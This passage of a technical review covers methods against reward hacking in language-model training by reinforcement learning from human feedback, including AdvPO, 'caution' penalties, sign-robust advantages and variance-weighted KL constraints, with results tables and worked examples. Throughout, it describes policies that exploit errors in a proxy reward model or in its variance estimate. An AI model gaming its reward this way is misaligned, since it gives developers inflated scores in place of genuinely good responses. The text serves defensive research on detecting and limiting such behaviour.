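A penalty on each response assumes the worst about all of them separately, even if no single reward function could be that bad for all of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their method, AdvPO. They look for the one set of final-layer weights, within a confidence region of radius b, that gives the lowest average reward over the policy's responses. They also subtract the average reward of a set of reference responses, such as human-written answers. The resulting penalty is

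b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where g is the policy's average embedding minus the references' average embedding, and M is their matrix of single embeddings.

For example, take M = diag(100, 1) and a policy that gives two responses equally often, with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). With b = 1 and the references left out, penalising each response separately gives an average penalty of 1.0. The average embedding is (1, 0), so the penalty on the whole policy is 0.1. It is smaller because lowering the weight of the second feature would hurt one response and help the other by the same amount. By the triangle inequality, the penalty on the average is never larger than the average of the separate penalties. Penalising the whole policy suits a developer who cares about the average result, but it gives no protection against a single bad response.

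Zhang and colleagues first checked whether their variance rose as a policy over-optimised a proxy reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size and scored its responses with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The uncertainty grew with the gap between proxy and gold scores. On the TL;DR summarisation dataset, disagreement among three smaller reward models did not grow steadily with that gap. However, both the uncertainty and the gap tend to increase during training, so this result does not show that the variance can identify which of several responses to one prompt is overrated.

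They then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the resulting policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, with ties left out. HH is a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| AdvPO against | HH: won / lost | TL;DR: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 36 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
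| The same variance, penalising each response | 36 / 25 | 67 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three, penalising each response | 43 / 31 | 77 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 37 / 31 | 74 / 17 |

On TL;DR, the reference responses account for much of AdvPO's improvement over ordinary PPO. Giving ordinary PPO the same references reduced AdvPO's lead from 57 percentage points to 16, and AdvPO without references lost heavily to the full version. The remaining 16-point lead is better evidence for the worst-case penalty than the original 57. Penalising each response using the same variance estimate also helped, beating ordinary PPO by 50% to 30% on TL;DR and by 34% to 27% on HH.

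### Penalising atypical responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unusual a response is without a kernel or a posterior distribution. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. They then use the network's squared error on a new response as the uncertainty and subtract it from the reward. They call this "caution" because the same kind of error has served as a "curiosity" bonus that rewards robots and game-playing agents for exploring unfamiliar situations.

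They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a language model of 3 billion parameters. They trained the small network only on answers to questions from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The other two benchmarks were MATH-500, with harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, with varied reasoning tasks. The accuracies with 512 samples were:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Uncertainty alone | Reward minus uncertainty |
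|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The middle column shows the results of returning the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score. On GSM8K, this accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained over the reward model alone. On the other two benchmarks, including the reward made the result worse. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from preferring typical responses, and there is little evidence that the uncertainty identifies where the reward is wrong.

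A case study in the paper suggests that format helps make an answer "typical" here. Out of 1,000 answers, the reward model ranked first a long, incorrect one that lacked the required final line giving the number. The combined score moved it to 996th place. On another question, a short, correct answer in the required format moved from 976th place to first. Format is a useful clue in school mathematics, but preferring familiar formats would be less useful where good answers can take many forms. To separate the two effects, a developer could compare caution with choosing the most common answer among the 512 samples.

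Using the reward model's features still matters. When the small network had to reproduce a random network's output instead, the best accuracy at 512 samples was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. Larger networks reproduced the features with about half the error of the small ones but reached only 78–80% accuracy, compared with 81–82%. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that reconstructs features too well also does so for unusual responses.

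A kriging variance measures how far a response is from those that annotators have compared, while caution measures how far it is from what the policy usually writes. If the policy often produces a kind of answer that nobody has labelled, kriging should give it a high variance, but caution gives it low uncertainty.

### Doubt about the direction of an update

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer samples a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get its advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. An error in the reward does the most harm if it reverses the sign of the advantage.

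Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the reward head's weights would have to change to reverse the sign. For an advantage A, an embedding z and a group average z̄, the smallest such change has length

Δ = |A| / |z − z̄|

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their embeddings are 1 and 5 units from the average, giving Δ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training makes the first response more probable and the second less. If a response scores below average but the sign of its advantage is doubtful, the method lowers its probability by less or even raises it, whereas an ordinary uncertainty penalty would lower it further.

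This method needs no training data for the reward model, but it treats every direction in the embedding as equally uncertain. Ono and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version that uses the matrix H from a Bayesian linear head. The standard deviation of the advantage is

s = √((z − z̄)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z̄))

and the probability that its sign is wrong is Φ(−|A|/s). An advantage of one standard deviation has a 16% chance of being wrong, and one of two standard deviations has a 2.3% chance. Replacing Δ with |A|/s in the multiplier gives the kriging counterpart of their method. It uses the variance of a difference, so the undetermined level of the rewards cancels. Ono and colleagues derive this version but do not test it.

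The experiments with the simpler version used groups of eight responses. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to a reference answer. BSPO keeps the policy close to behaviour that the data support. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
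| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble of three with a penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| Sign-robustness | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

Sign-robustness did best in five of the six comparisons Ono and colleagues ran, including three with larger models, but it did no better than ordinary training in the middle column. The ensemble did surprisingly badly on TL;DR with the Pythia model, and using larger members did not improve it, so Coste and colleagues' success with ensembles does not carry over to every task. For every method, Ono and colleagues chose the settings with the highest gold-model win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the absolute figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

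Another test separated the two parts of Δ, the size of the advantage and the distance from the group average. The win rate in the first column was 21.0% for ordinary training, 54.3% when the multiplier depended only on the size of the advantage, and 60.0% for the full method. As with caution, a simpler preference therefore explains most of the improvement. About 33 of the 39 points gained came from ignoring or reversing small advantages, which requires no measure of how unusual a response is. The distance from the group average accounts for the other six.

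### Comparison with a KL penalty

A KL charge also discourages a policy from moving to unfamiliar responses, and it requires no variance. With a charge of size β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(score(y)/β)

If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and the score is the predicted reward, B is exp(0.6/0.5), or about 3.3, times as likely as A at β = 0.5. Raising β to 2 lowers this ratio to 1.35, but no value of β makes A more likely than B. With the variance penalty at β = 0.5, the ratio becomes exp(−0.36/0.5), so B is about half as likely as A. A stronger KL penalty weakens every preference for a higher-scoring response, whether or not data support it, while a variance penalty can reverse a preference when few data support the higher score.

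In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a KL penalty alone prevented overoptimisation only with a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With an ensemble and a variance penalty, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the score. Ono and colleagues also found that the two kinds of limit work best together. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without sign-robustness, but at 0.005 and 0.01, adding sign-robustness gave better results than the KL penalty alone.

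Stopping early is an even simpler alternative. With the Pythia model on TL;DR, ordinary reinforcement learning peaked at a win rate of 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while sign-robustness peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. The advantage of sign-robustness is about 39 points when both methods run to the end, but about four to six points if ordinary training stops at its peak. Finding that peak requires a gold model or regular human ratings, so the main practical benefit of sign-robustness may be that it makes the stopping time less critical.

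A developer can also combine the two quantities in one constraint. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, weight the KL divergence by the variance of each response's reward:

E[σ²(y) · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))] ≤ ε

The limit on how far a policy can move from the reference policy can be weighted by variance, so that moving probability to an uncertain response uses up more of the limit. Banerjee and Gopalan analyse this method using squared distance instead of KL divergence. They prove that, if reward errors are independent and Gaussian, the weighting makes the new policy less likely to be worse than the reference. In a simulation with 1,000 responses whose variances ranged from 3 to 100, weighting left the average return unchanged and reduced its standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.04. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.12.

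Their formula for the best policy under the KL version needs a correction. They give π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/(βσ²(y))), up to a constant factor, where r̂ is the predicted reward and β is now the multiplier for this constraint. Under that formula, adding a constant to every reward would change the policy, although comparisons cannot determine the constant. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one introduces a further number ν for each prompt:

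π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r̂(y) − ν)/(βσ²(y)) − 1)

A constant added to the reward now goes into ν and cancels. When the variance is large, the predicted reward hardly affects the response's probability, whether that reward is high or low.

### Good responses lost and confident errors kept

Penalties and thresholds reject some excellent responses because they are unusual. Suppose the best familiar response has a known reward of 1.0, and there are 100 unfamiliar ones whose rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Kriging predicts their mean of 0 for each, so an optimiser would return the familiar response even without a penalty. Yet about 16 of the unfamiliar responses are better, and the best of them has an expected reward of 2.5. No rule can find it from the existing data alone, so the developer has to collect more ratings, and the variance shows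 where they would be most informative.

A variance penalty cannot correct a confident error, where the model overrates a response but gives it the same variance as its competitors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the necessary assumption that the expected error of the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the uncertainty. Its method gives rewards less weight where several value networks disagree or where simulated annotators vary. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds and simulated control tasks. But a confident error violates the assumption, and disagreement among annotators reflects noise rather than a lack of data.

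A variance penalty also lets the optimiser exploit errors in the variance estimate. Suppose the correct variance is 1 for all responses, but the model estimates 0.04 for one in a hundred. Subtracting the variance then gives those responses an advantage of 0.96 over equally good ones. A search through thousands of candidates will tend to select responses with underestimated variances as well as overestimated rewards, so the variance can be least reliable for the selected responses. When people rate these responses, the developer should therefore include some with a low estimated variance.
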